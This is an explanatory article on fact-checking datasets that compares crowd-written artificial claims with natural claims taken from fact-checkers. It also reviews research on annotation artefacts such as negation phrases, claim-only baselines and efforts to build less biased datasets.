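# Artificial and natural claims in fact-checking datasets: annotation bias and what a verifier learns

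## What are artificial and natural claims, and how is each kind produced?

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether factual statements are true. Journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact and Snopes do this work by hand, and a single statement can take them several hours or days (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2022, *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*). For more than a decade, researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, have tried to automate some of this work with machine-learning models. These models learn from examples, so someone has to supply thousands of statements with a verdict on each.

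Researchers pay people to write artificial claims, mostly by altering sentences from Wikipedia. They gather natural claims from statements that politicians, newspapers and social media users have made and that journalists have already checked. People asked to write false claims tend to reuse the same few phrases, and a model can learn those phrases instead of learning to read evidence. Natural claims are scarcer, and nobody designed them to be checkable. It is therefore unclear what a model learns from either kind, and how well a model trained on artificial claims can judge natural ones.

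### The task and how researchers score it

In fact-checking, a *claim* is a short statement, usually one sentence, that somebody wants to check. *Evidence* is the text they check it against, from one sentence to a set of web pages. For example, the claim "Telemundo is an English-language television network" comes from FEVER, the best-known dataset in the field. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) uses it as an example of the false claims that research systems usually face. An encyclopedia sentence that describes Telemundo as a Spanish-language network would *refute* this claim but *support* the claim that Telemundo is a television network. A sentence about who owns Telemundo would do neither, so the verdict would be *not enough information*, or NEI. A *verifier* is a model that takes a claim and some evidence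 and returns one of these three verdicts.

The three verdicts describe how the evidence bears on the claim rather than whether the claim is true. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, chose them because Wikipedia was their only source of evidence, and they did not think it the only source worth consulting. Datasets that come from journalism often use verdicts such as "true" and "half-true", because a journalist reached the verdict after looking for whatever evidence would settle the matter.

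Guo and colleagues divide fact-checking into three stages. Claim detection selects the claims worth checking. A statement that over six million Americans had COVID-19 in January qualifies but "water is wet" does not, and "I woke up at 7 am today" is excluded because nobody could find evidence on it. Evidence retrieval then searches for texts that bear on the claim, and claim verification produces the verdict, sometimes with a written justification. The dispute over artificial and natural claims is mostly about verification, but it also involves retrieval because a verifier's accuracy is limited by the texts it receives.

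The simplest score for a verifier is *accuracy*, the share of claims on which it returns the right verdict. Accuracy means little without a point of comparison, usually the *majority baseline*, which is the accuracy of a program that gives every claim the most common verdict in the dataset. This program would score 33 percent on FEVER's test set, which has equal numbers of all three verdicts. It would score 55 percent on FEVER's training data, where that share of the claims has the verdict "supported".

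Accuracy can mislead when one verdict is much more common than another in a dataset. Suppose the evidence refutes 80 of the 100 claims in a test set and supports the other 20. A program that always answers "refutes" is 80 percent accurate but has learned nothing. The F1 score, calculated separately for each verdict, shows this failure. For "refutes", precision (P) is the share of the program's "refutes" answers that are right, recall (R) is the share of refuted claims that it catches, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). The program's precision is 0.8 and its recall is 1, so its F1 for "refutes" is 0.89. Its F1 for "supports" is 0. *Macro-F1* averages the F1 scores with equal weight for each verdict, however rare, and is 0.44 here.

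### Writing claims: FEVER

Thorne and colleagues built FEVER because the existing datasets were either tiny or lacked usable evidence. Andreas Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel had assembled 106 claims from PolitiFact and Channel 4 News in 2014, and the Fake News Challenge, a 2017 contest, used 300. Journalists explained their verdicts in prose, but a program could not tell from it which sentence of which source had decided the case. Thorne and colleagues therefore started from the evidence instead and had people write 185,445 claims to go with it.

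The team sampled sentences from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, as they stood in June 2017. An annotator saw one of these sentences and wrote claims from it, each stating a single fact about the subject of the page. Claims based on that sentence alone would have been little more than paraphrases, so the annotator also saw a "dictionary" of the terms it linked to, each with the first sentence of its own Wikipedia page. For example, a sentence listing India's neighbours came with an entry describing China as the world's most populous country, so an annotator could write that India has a land border with the world's most populous country. The guidelines ruled out pronouns, cautious wording such as "might be" and, at this step, any outside knowledge.

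Next the annotators altered the claims. The guidelines set out six kinds of alteration, or mutation, and illustrated them on the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK":

- Rephrasing: "President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom."
- Negation: "Obama has never been to the UK before."
- Substitution of something similar: Obama visited France.
- Substitution of something dissimilar: Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner.
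- Making the claim more specific: Obama made a state visit to London.
- Making it more general: Obama visited a country in the EU.

The Telemundo claim looks like a similar substitution. Somebody probably started from a sentence about a Spanish-language network and swapped the language.

Annotators had about a minute for each mutation and could now use their own knowledge. In trials, most of them struggled to negate a claim except by inserting the word "not", so the researchers redesigned the screen to show all six kinds of mutation at once and highlight any mutation that contained "not". This discouraged the use of the word, but later studies found that annotators used other stock negative phrases instead.

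Mutating a claim does not determine whether it is true. Obama may have visited France as well, and a more general version of a true claim is still true. Annotators therefore labelled every claim, original or mutated, in a separate round. They knew which page a claim came from but not which sentence. They saw the opening section of that page and of the pages it linked to, could add any other Wikipedia page, and marked the sentences that supported or refuted the claim. They were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim. They labelled a claim NEI if no amount of information from Wikipedia could support or refute it.

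The labellers followed strict rules about what counts as a refutation. Thorne and colleagues advised labelling the claim "Shakira is Canadian" NEI unless a page contained more explicit evidence, because Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer but people can hold two citizenships. Similarly, a list of someone's films could not refute the claim that the person had acted in another one. This caution probably helps explain why refuted claims make up only a fifth of the training data (29,775, against 80,035 supported and 35,639 NEI). It also means that a refuted claim in FEVER generally contradicts a sentence in Wikipedia directly, as the Telemundo claim does.

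FEVER's labels are good by the usual standards. Five annotators independently labelled a sample of 7,506 claims, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The researchers also checked 227 examples and found 91.2 percent of them correct, with only four outright wrong verdicts. A team of 50 native speakers of American English, trained by the researchers or experienced colleagues, wrote and labelled the claims, and half of the team only wrote claims. Later papers tend to call FEVER's claims crowd-sourced, which is a little loose for work by a trained team.

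Claims labelled NotEnoughInfo (NEI) have no evidence, but a verifier still needs text as input for them during training. Thorne and colleagues tried using either a random Wikipedia sentence or a sentence from the page that their search component ranked closest to the claim. When their better model received the correct evidence for all other claims, it reached 88 percent accuracy with random sentences and 81 percent with sentences from the closest page. A random sentence usually has nothing to do with the claim, so the model could score higher by recognising NEI from the mismatch. But when the system had to find its own evidence, and a verdict counted only if the evidence was also right, the model trained on random sentences scored 24 percent, while the one trained on sentences from the closest page scored 33 percent.

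### Collecting claims: LIAR and MultiFC

A natural claim is one that somebody made for their own reasons, before any researcher took an interest in it. A journalist thought it worth checking and verified it, so researchers building a dataset mostly have to download and clean existing fact-checks.

LIAR is the simplest example of this. In *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, Wang (2017) took 12,836 short statements from PolitiFact, most of them from 2007 to 2016. They originally appeared in news releases, interviews, campaign speeches, television advertisements, debates and Facebook posts. In one, Nancy Pelosi said that the health care law would bring "everybody" cheaper insurance and better care. PolitiFact rated this false, partly because the study her own staff cited suggested that some people would pay more. The site's editors grade statements on a six-point scale: pants on fire, false, barely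 true, half true, mostly true and true. Apart from "pants on fire", which has 1,050 statements, the grades are similar in size, and always predicting the most common one would be right about 21 percent of the time. To check whether the grades were reasonable, Wang read a sample of the journalists' reports and agreed with their verdicts at a kappa of 0.82.

Each statement in LIAR comes with its speaker, the speaker's party, job and home state, and a count of the speaker's earlier ratings. The journalists' reports also link to their sources. But Wang's models predicted the rating using only the statement's wording and these facts about the speaker, so the task as he set it includes no evidence.

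Augenstein, Lioma and colleagues (2019), in *MultiFC*, drew on more sites and added evidence. They listed every active English-language fact-checking site they could find, 38 in all, and got usable claims from 26. They could not crawl ten of the sites, and others published no verdict labels. They downloaded 43,837 claims, of which 36,534 remained after cleaning and 34,918 after they dropped claims whose label occurred fewer than five times. Cleaning included deleting sentences that gave the site's verdict within the claim text. They also found 202 duplicates, 69 of which had different labels, although most differed only slightly ("not true" on one site, "mostly false" on another).

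The labels were the harder problem. Each site has its own set of 2 to 27 labels, for a total of 165. Some fit obviously on a scale of truth, but others, such as "misattributed", "not the whole story" and "grass roots movement!", do not. Augenstein and colleagues gave up on mapping them to a common scale and built a model that learned from the data how the labels relate to one another. On the site with 27 labels, their best model had a micro-F1 of 0.43, which is the same as accuracy for single-label tasks. Its macro-F1 was only 0.05 because it did tolerably on the common labels but hardly ever got a rare one right. This gap shows why macro-F1 became the usual score for data of this kind.

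To collect evidence, the team searched Google for the exact text of each claim and stored the top ten results. Nobody checked whether those pages supported the claim, refuted it or were relevant to it. In FEVER, by contrast, an annotator marked the deciding sentence by hand. AVeriTeC, a later dataset, pairs real-world claims with evidence that annotators gathered from the open web.

Natural claims are not a representative sample of what people say, because journalists choose claims that are prominent or potentially harmful. Glockner and colleagues collected 20,274 PolitiFact verdicts from 2007 to 2021 and found that the site increasingly checked false claims after 2016. By 2021, fewer than a tenth of the claims it checked were correct.

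### Where the line runs

The terms "natural" and "artificial" became common in large part through Guo and colleagues, who divided verification datasets into 24 with natural inputs and 16 with artificial ones. They define artificial claims as those created for verification research, and say that creating them gives researchers better control over the complexity of the task. In *A Systematic Survey of Claim Verification*, Zerong, Li and colleagues (2025) explain that this control lets researchers choose the balance of verdicts and the kind of reasoning a claim requires, such as combining facts from several pages. Researchers can't do this with statements taken from a campaign speech. For FEVER, though, quantity and machine-readable evidence seem to have been stronger motives.

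Pan, Zhang and Kan (2023), in *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification*, define the terms by source. Natural claims are ones researchers have crawled from websites, textbooks, forums and similar sources, and artificial claims are ones crowd workers have written. The two definitions agree on the clear cases but differ on claims that have a real source but that a person or program has rewritten.

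*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the SciFact dataset of scientific claims, calls FEVER's claims synthetic because annotators made them by altering sentences from the articles that would later serve as evidence. This gives a third criterion, whether the writer was looking at the evidence. It seems the most useful of the three because it explains how a claim comes to share words with its evidence. Someone who edits a sentence keeps most of its words, including some that the subject doesn't require and that a writer who had never seen the sentence would have no reason to use.

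Other papers divide claims differently. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) separates human-authored claims from model-generated ones, so an annotator's sentence about Telemundo and a senator's boast both count as human-authored. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) contrasts expert or curated claims with real-world and social ones, and describes SciFact's claims as expert-written, although Wadden and colleagues had called them natural.

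The clearest difference between artificial and natural datasets, however one draws the line between them, is size. FEVER has 185,445 claims, and VitaminC, an artificial dataset that researchers built from revisions to Wikipedia pages, has 488,904. MultiFC, the largest of the natural datasets of short statements that Guo and colleagues list from fact-checking sites, is a fifth of FEVER's size. Most of the gap exists because an artificial claim takes a few minutes of an annotator's time, while a natural one takes hours or days of a journalist's. Generating claims with programs takes even less human time. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026) used algorithms to pick out noteworthy figures from 434 statistical tables of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and produced 78,503 claims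 in four languages.

Natural claims also tend to be longer, but less reliably so. FEVER's claims average 9.4 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) and LIAR's average 17.9. Climate-FEVER, which despite its name consists of real claims about climate change from the internet, has the highest average in Pan and colleagues' counts across datasets, at almost 23. But claims in FoolMeTwice, written by players of an online game trying to fool one another, average 15.3 tokens, compared with 13.8 in SciFact. Park, Min and colleagues (2021) suggest in *FaVIQ* that the players write long claims because they mean to be difficult. Short claims therefore result more from annotators writing quickly than from the claims being invented.

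Artificial and natural claims overlap little in topic. FEVER's claims come from popular Wikipedia pages and are often about actors, films, bands and countries. LIAR's most common subjects are the economy, health care and taxes. The names that appear most often in MultiFC are the United States, Barack Obama and the Republican Party, with Brad Pitt and Jennifer Aniston further down the list because some of its source sites check celebrity gossip. Part of the difference was deliberate. FEVER's labellers had instructions to flag anything to do with death, recent large-scale disasters, or controversial religious and social statements, all of which fact-checkers often cover. They also flagged claims with words like "many" or "several", which politicians often use, as too ambiguous to judge.

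How much a claim's wording overlaps with its evidence depends on how the claim was produced. FEVER's writers made small edits to a reference sentence, as Park and colleagues observe, so claim and evidence share much of their vocabulary. Claims from social media differ widely in wording from their evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* notes that informal language makes it harder even to find the relevant document.

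### Claims that are partly natural

Most research papers divide claims into artificial and natural. This division works for FEVER and LIAR, but not for a group of datasets that are generally classed as natural even though nobody ever asserted their false claims.

SciFact's true claims begin as citation sentences, in which one scientific article reports what another found. Wadden and colleagues showed each sentence to annotators, a mix of language-processing specialists and life-science students, who wrote up to three simple claims from it without seeing the cited article's abstract. The abstract then served as evidence. This method is good for producing claims that are independent of their evidence, but almost none of them are false, because scientists seldom cite a paper for the opposite of what it says. To obtain refuted claims, an expert in language processing wrote negations of existing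 ones, taking care to avoid giveaways like "not". Of the 1,409 claims, 337 are labeled "refutes".

Saakyan, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2021) built *COVID-Fact* by collecting true claims from Reddit and negating them automatically. They started with 22,646 posts on r/COVID19, a strictly moderated forum where every post must link to a reputable source. They kept only titles that were full sentences and discarded unpopular posts and doubtful sources, which left 1,296 true claims. A language model fine-tuned on SciFact then identified the most important words in each claim, a second model proposed replacements, and a third scored how strongly each result contradicted the original. "Oxford vaccine triggers immune response" became "Oxford vaccine inhibits immune response". Some substitutions were odder. In one, mice in the UK received something that people had received in the original.

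COVID-Fact's cut-off for the contradiction score was a compromise. In a sample judged by crowd workers, 76 percent of the candidates above the cut-off contradicted the original claim, so some of the 2,790 claims labelled false may not be false. A program produced two thirds of the dataset's 4,086 claims by replacing a word or phrase, although the paper describes the whole set as real-world claims. Changing "triggers" to "inhibits" is much the same operation as changing a Spanish-language network to an English-language one.

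By contrast, the contradicted claims in HealthVer, which also deals with COVID-19, are real-world claims that scientific articles turned out to contradict, according to *Robust Claim Verification Through Fact Detection* (2024). *Check-COVID* (Wang, Harwood and colleagues, 2023) contains both kinds, combining sentences by journalists with sentences composed by annotators for a total of 1,504 claims. Zerong and colleagues nevertheless cite it as a corpus with real-world claims.

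FaVIQ is harder to classify as artificial or natural. Park and colleagues wanted false claims that reflect real confusion, so they looked for it in questions that people had typed into Google. Somebody who asks when a film was made may not realise that it has two dates, one for filming and one for release. An earlier dataset had split such questions into their possible readings, each with its own answer. If a film was shot in 2000 and came out in 2001, pairing each reading with its own answer gives two true claims, and swapping the answers gives two false ones, that it was shot in 2001 and that it came out in 2000. A language model, trained on examples that the researchers had converted by hand, turned the pairs into sentences.

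About 26,000 of FaVIQ's 188,000 claims come from ambiguous questions. The rest come from ordinary questions, with a question-answering program supplying the wrong answers. Three native speakers rated 81 percent of the sampled claims from ambiguous questions, and 89 percent of the others, as natural as a human-written sentence. Here "natural" refers to how a claim reads, not whether anyone ever asserted it. As far as the data show, nobody did, though a real person could easily make the mistake behind a crossed-over claim. The program's wrong answers are less closely related to human error.

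Glockner and colleagues classified sixteen datasets with natural input by where their *false* claims come from. Ten contained real-world misinformation, among them MultiFC, HealthVer, Climate-FEVER and an extended version of LIAR. Four had "generated" false claims: SciFact, COVID-Fact, FoolMeTwice and WikiFactCheck, a Wikipedia-based set that Guo and colleagues had counted as artificial. In the other two, FaVIQ and a smaller set that also started from search queries, the false claims were "paraphrased" from what users had asked.

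Fact-checking datasets are best classified by how their false claims were produced, because a verifier's purpose is to catch falsehoods. A dataset can have flawless true claims and still teach a model nothing about the falsehoods people spread. Pan and colleagues test whether training on artificial claims carries over to natural ones, and they count SciFact, COVID-Fact and FaVIQ as natural. The false claims in these datasets are manufactured, so the tests partly measure transfer from one kind of manufactured falsehood to another.

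The table below orders eleven datasets by the origin of their false claims, from the most artificial to the most natural. The order of neighbouring rows is a matter of judgement. For instance, FaVIQ and SciFact could swap places if who wrote the sentence mattered more than whose confusion it expresses. The last column gives the class that surveys usually assign.

| Dataset | Origin of the true claims | Origin of the false claims | Usual class |
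|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Annotators, from Wikipedia sentences | Annotators, mostly by altering those claims | Artificial |
| VitaminC | Claims based on revisions to Wikipedia | The same claims, paired with a version of the page that contradicts them | Artificial |
| FoolMeTwice | Players of a game, from Wikipedia | The same players, trying to deceive | Artificial |
| WikiFactCheck | Wikipedia text with its references | Generated from the true claims | Surveys disagree |
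| COVID-Fact | Titles of Reddit posts | A language model, by replacing a word or phrase | Natural |
| SciFact | Specialists and students, from citation sentences | An expert, by negating existing claims | Natural |
| FaVIQ | Search questions with the right answer, rewritten by a model | Search questions with a wrong answer, rewritten by a model | Natural |
| HealthVer | Real-world claims about COVID-19 | Real-world claims about COVID-19 | Natural |
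| Climate-FEVER | Claims about climate change from the internet | Claims about climate change from the internet | Natural |
| LIAR | Public statements that PolitiFact checked | Public statements that PolitiFact checked | Natural |
| MultiFC | Claims from 26 fact-checking sites | Claims from 26 fact-checking sites | Natural |

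## Which give-away patterns have been found in crowd-written claims?

The stock phrases that people reuse when they write false claims are *annotation artefacts*. They come from how people made the dataset, and they predict the verdict without being a reason for it. For example, the claim that Obama has never been to the UK is false because he has been there. The same claim would be true of many other people, so the word "never" is no reason to call a claim false.

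### The claim-only test

Researchers measure artefacts by training a classifier on claims and their verdicts, without the evidence, and then testing it on new claims. If the wording of a claim doesn't help predict its verdict, this *claim-only classifier* can do no better than the majority baseline, so any accuracy above that baseline must come from the claims themselves.

The test comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). Fact verification is much the same task, with the evidence as premise and the claim as hypothesis. For SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 such pairs, crowd workers saw a photo caption and were asked to write three new sentences: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely not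 true.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on SNLI's hypotheses without their captions. The classifier treated each hypothesis as a bag of words and word pairs, but labelled 67.0 percent of the test set correctly, against a majority baseline of 34.3 percent.

The words behind this score reflect how the crowd workers wrote their sentences. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" marked contradictions. So did "sleeping", because somebody asleep is not doing what the caption describes, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Some word choices seem to have come from the instructions. The guidelines illustrated entailment by turning "Two dogs are running through a field" into a sentence about animals outdoors, and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs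 of entailment. Length was also a clue. Half of the sentences with twelve or more tokens were neutral, since an easy way to write a neutral sentence was to add a reason or purpose that the caption didn't mention.

Negative words still stand out in recent work. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top features of contradiction for a hypothesis-only model. This is expected while researchers keep training on SNLI, because its sentences haven't changed. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports artefacts in newer data too, in sentences written by language models.

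In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, and their classifier beat the majority baseline on six. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and its successor MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people had written the hypotheses. In five others, people had only judged sentences taken from elsewhere, and the classifier did not beat the baseline on three of those.

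Bad grammar, as well as particular words, can give away a label. In one of the ten datasets, a program had replaced words with supposed synonyms, and bad replacements produced broken sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 50 of the "not entailed" sentences that their classifier had labelled correctly and found only 20 percent grammatical. The classifier had apparently learned to treat bad grammar as a sign of that label.

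However, a claim-only classifier can't detect patterns in how a claim relates to its evidence. In SNLI, 8.8 percent of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2 percent of other hypotheses. A model that sees both sentences could use this overlap as a shortcut. A dataset can therefore pass the claim-only test and still contain give-away patterns.

### The word pairs in FEVER

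Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, applied the test to FEVER by training BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text including Wikipedia, on the claims without the evidence. The test set's labels are hidden, so they scored BERT on the development set, a labelled portion that FEVER's makers had held back from training. BERT scored 61.7 percent, against a baseline of 33.3 percent because the three verdicts are equally common in that set.

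Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, got almost the same result, 61.5 percent, with RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. When they left out the NEI claims, so that guessing would be right half the time, RoBERTa scored 79.1 percent. They also found patterns in the real-world claims of MultiFC and LIAR-PLUS, an extended version of LIAR, but attributed these to political viewpoints rather than annotators' shortcuts.

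How much evidence improves the score depends on which systems are compared. The leading system from FEVER's first contest scored 69.7 percent on the three verdicts, only eight points more than BERT scored from the claim alone. But systems in that contest had to find their own evidence, and often found the wrong sentences. When Thorne and Vlachos gave RoBERTa the evidence that the annotators had marked, it scored 88.9 percent, 27 points more than without evidence.

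To find the wording responsible, Schuster and colleagues ranked pairs of neighbouring words by *local mutual information*, or LMI. For a word pair w and a verdict l,

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l|w) / p(l) )

Here p(l|w) is the share of the pair's occurrences that fall in claims with verdict l, and p(l) is the overall share of that verdict. Their ratio measures how much the pair raises the chance of guessing the verdict correctly. p(w, l) is the number of times the pair occurs in claims with verdict l, divided by the total number of word-pair occurrences in the dataset. Without this factor, a pair that occurred only once, in a refuted claim, would have a p(l|w) of 1 and top the list despite being useless for judging other claims.

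In the training set, p(l|w) is 0.83 for the phrase "did not" and the verdict "refutes", while p(l) is roughly 0.205, since only about a fifth of all claims are refuted. A claim with "did not" in it is therefore about four times as likely to be refuted as a claim picked at random. Dividing the published LMI of 0.001478 by the natural logarithm of the ratio (ln 4.05 = 1.40) gives a p(w, l) of about 0.00106. This is one in every 950 word pairs, which is a lot for a single phrase in a dataset that covers thousands of subjects.

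The ten pairs with the highest LMI for "refutes" are below. They skip some small words, so "incapable being" stands for "incapable of being".

| Word pair | LMI in training set (millionths) | Share refuted, training set | Share refuted, development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 1478 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| yet to | 721 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| does not | 680 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| refused to | 638 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
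| failed to | 613 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| only ever | 526 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| incapable being | 511 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| to be | 438 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| unable to | 369 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| not have | 352 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

"To be" is an exception, because only half of its occurrences are in refuted claims. It still ranks above "unable to" because it appears in refuted claims about twice as often as "unable to" does. Some of those occurrences are presumably part of longer phrases like "refused to be". These shares are mostly higher in the development set, partly because a third of the claims there are refuted rather than a fifth.

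Nearly all of these phrases express negation, which Schuster and colleagues attribute to the way annotators altered claims to make them false. Wikipedia's sentences are mostly true, and the quickest way to make a true sentence false is to negate it. Negating false sentences would have put "did not" into true claims too, but the annotators had little occasion to do so. Only three of the ten pairs contain "not", which FEVER's makers had tried to discourage, but "yet to", "refused to", "failed to", "incapable of being" and "unable to" also express negation.

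FEVER's strict rules about refutation probably made the pattern stronger. A swapped nationality, as in "Shakira is Canadian", could easily be labelled NEI, whereas a flat denial of something on the page was certain to be refuted. "Only ever" has a similar effect. Wikipedia describes Shakira as a singer, songwriter and dancer, so adding "only ever" to the true claim that she has been a dancer makes it false.

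The other two verdicts have weaker cues. "At least", "least one" and "person who" are cues for "supports", and they seem to come from the instruction to make a claim more general, which keeps a true claim true. In the training set, 90 percent of the uses of "person who" are in supported claims. However, 55 percent of all training claims are supported, so no phrase can make that verdict even twice as likely. The highest LMI for this verdict is 271 millionths.

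The top word pairs for NEI include "worked with", "award winning" and "finished college", which may be details that annotators added to make a claim more specific and that Wikipedia didn't confirm. The names Wyatt Earp, Will Ferrell and Tim Rice are also among the top pairs. None of the three names appears in the development claims, so learning to associate them with NEI didn't help a classifier there.

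The pattern extends beyond the ten phrases in the table. Schuster and colleagues searched the development set for the 1,000 top-ranked word pairs from the training set for each verdict. About 34 percent of refuted claims, 33 percent of supported claims and 16 percent of NEI claims contained at least one of the pairs for their own verdict. Many of the lower-ranked pairs predict the verdict poorly, though. Only 59.5 percent of the claims containing one of the 1,000 "refutes" pairs were refuted.

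### Patterns or knowledge?

A classifier might also judge a claim correctly without evidence because its training data contained the relevant fact, just as someone who has heard of Telemundo can reject the claim that it broadcasts in English without looking it up. BERT was trained on Wikipedia, the source of FEVER's claims, so some of its 61.7 percent accuracy without evidence could come from facts it learned there rather than from artefacts in the claims.

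Poliak and colleagues found that their classifier did well on one dataset mostly through knowledge of which kinds of thing are sentient. It used this to judge statements such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". They regard this as a different kind of bias, and not strictly wrong for a system meant to understand language, but anyone testing whether a model reads evidence still has to allow for it.

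A verifier's knowledge can also go out of date. Schuster and colleagues give the example "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true of the tennis player Simona Halep until July 2019. A verifier that reads her updated Wikipedia page should change its verdict, but one that relies on what it learned before then will not.

To separate the two explanations, Schuster and colleagues needed a classifier whose prior knowledge they could remove. They couldn't do this with BERT, so they used InferSent, an older model that represents each word by a list of numbers called a word vector. Researchers usually compute these vectors in advance from a large collection of text, so words used in similar ways have similar vectors, and the vectors contain some knowledge of the world. The team trained one version of InferSent with pretrained vectors and another with random ones. The pretrained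 version scored 57.3 percent on FEVER's claims, and the random version scored 54.1 percent.

The version with random vectors had no information about any word before training, so its rise from 33.3 to 54.1 percent came entirely from FEVER's training claims. That gain of 20.8 points is nearly three quarters of BERT's 28.4-point gain. Schuster and colleagues conjecture that world knowledge is not the main reason claim-only classifiers succeed, and the experiment supports this for the models of 2019.

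The 20.8 points may not all come from artefacts, because a model can also learn about the world from 145,000 training claims. For example, 79 percent of the training occurrences of "American actor" are in supported claims. Annotators may have a habit of using the phrase in supported claims, or the phrase may often be true of a claim's subject because many popular Wikipedia pages are about American actors.

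The 3.2-point difference between the two versions doesn't measure knowledge alone either. Pretrained vectors also help a model detect artefacts, since a model trained to treat "refused to" as a sign that a claim is false can do the same with "declined to" if the vectors are similar. Word vectors also hold much less knowledge than BERT does. BERT's further 4.4 points could come from stored facts or from better processing of phrasing, and the experiment can't separate the two.

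### Datasets made with the problem in mind

*FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a successor to FEVER, shows that annotators can write false claims with much weaker give-away patterns. Trained annotators wrote its 87,026 claims from Wikipedia's text and tables. A BERT classifier given only the claims reached 58 percent accuracy, compared with 56 percent for always choosing the most common label.

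Raw accuracies are hard to compare across datasets with different baselines. A simple alternative is to measure how much of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score a model closes using the claim alone, which is (a − b)/(1 − b) for accuracy a and baseline b. This is (0.617 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333), or about 43 percent, for FEVER and (0.58 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or about 5 percent, for FEVEROUS. The FEVEROUS figure is rough because the published accuracies have only two digits, and rounding could move it by a couple of points either way.

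The FEVEROUS team changed several things at once, so it is hard to say which helped. During annotation, they monitored how strongly each word was associated with each verdict, using a normalised form of mutual information in which 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. They found no strong association between any word and a verdict.

They also controlled what the annotators wrote. Each annotator saw a highlighted passage or table and wrote three claims. The first had to use only the highlighted material. The researchers decided in advance whether it should be true or false, in equal numbers, because annotators otherwise tended to write true claims. The second had to bring in further information. The third was a mutation of one of the other two, as in FEVER, but with fixed probabilities: 30 percent negations, 30 percent substitutions, 15 percent more specific versions, 15 percent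 more general versions, and 10 percent paraphrases. To make a first claim false, an annotator could change a figure or a comparison in a table, which leaves no telltale phrase.

A change in the labelling rules may also have mattered. Aly and colleagues told labellers to mark a claim as refuted if the evidence would make them feel misled by the claim. "Shakira is Canadian" therefore counts as refuted in FEVEROUS, and a claim no longer has to be a blunt denial to be labelled that way.

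Mutated claims were still associated with the "refuted" label, at 0.23 on the normalised scale, which Aly and colleagues attribute to the negations and substitutions. They don't consider this a problem because they don't reveal which claims are mutations. A model might still recognise a mutation by its wording, but the claim-only result suggests that this would help it very little. The classifier was able to find patterns in the claims, since the same set-up predicted whether a claim needed sentences, table cells or both as evidence with 62 percent accuracy, against a baseline of 43 percent.

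Researchers disagree about whether the claims in SciFact, whose expert-written negations avoid words like "not", contain artefacts. Wadden and colleagues trained a claim-only RoBERTa on the dataset and got 44.5 percent accuracy. They call this very poor and take it as reassurance that the negations left no obvious artefacts. Always answering "supports" would be right for 124 of the 300 development claims, or 41 percent. But in *Generating Scientific Claims for Zero-Shot Scientific Fact Checking*, Wright, Wadden and colleagues (2022) found that a claim-only model trained on SciFact scored well above both the majority baseline and random guessing. They concluded that SciFact's claims probably contain artefacts, and more of them than the machine-generated claims they were testing.

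The two results may be compatible. Wright and colleagues give their other fact-checking scores as macro-F1. If they did so here too, the majority baseline, which always answers "supports", scored just under 0.2, because its F1 is about 0.58 for that verdict and 0 for the other two. A classifier that spreads its answers over all three verdicts can easily double this score while hardly improving on the baseline's accuracy. Wright and colleagues also point out that a pretrained model should beat random guessing even without artefacts, because its training data probably included some of the science. SciFact has only 809 training claims, too few for a classifier to learn subtle patterns, so a low score is weaker evidence of clean data than it would be for a dataset of FEVER's size.

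If artefacts come from the instruction to falsify, crowd workers who don't have to falsify anything should leave few. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, with a dataset later renamed AmbiFC. They gave crowd workers yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine and asked them to reword each as a statement, keeping as many of the original words as possible. Nobody had yet checked whether the statements were true, and it made no difference to the rewording. For example, "Is sweet Italian sausage the same as mild?" became "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild."

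A BERT model that saw only the claims scored 62.2 percent on the dataset, against a baseline of 60.5. This small gap understates how much the claims give away, because each claim appears with five or six sections of a Wikipedia page, most of them irrelevant, and no classifier could tell from the claim alone which section it was paired with. Without the irrelevant sections, the model scored 71.7 percent against a baseline of 68.6, which is about 10 percent of the way from the baseline to a perfect score. Some of the remaining cues came from the searchers who wrote the original questions. Questions containing "has never" already leaned towards one answer, although this and similar phrases occur in less than 2 percent of the dataset.

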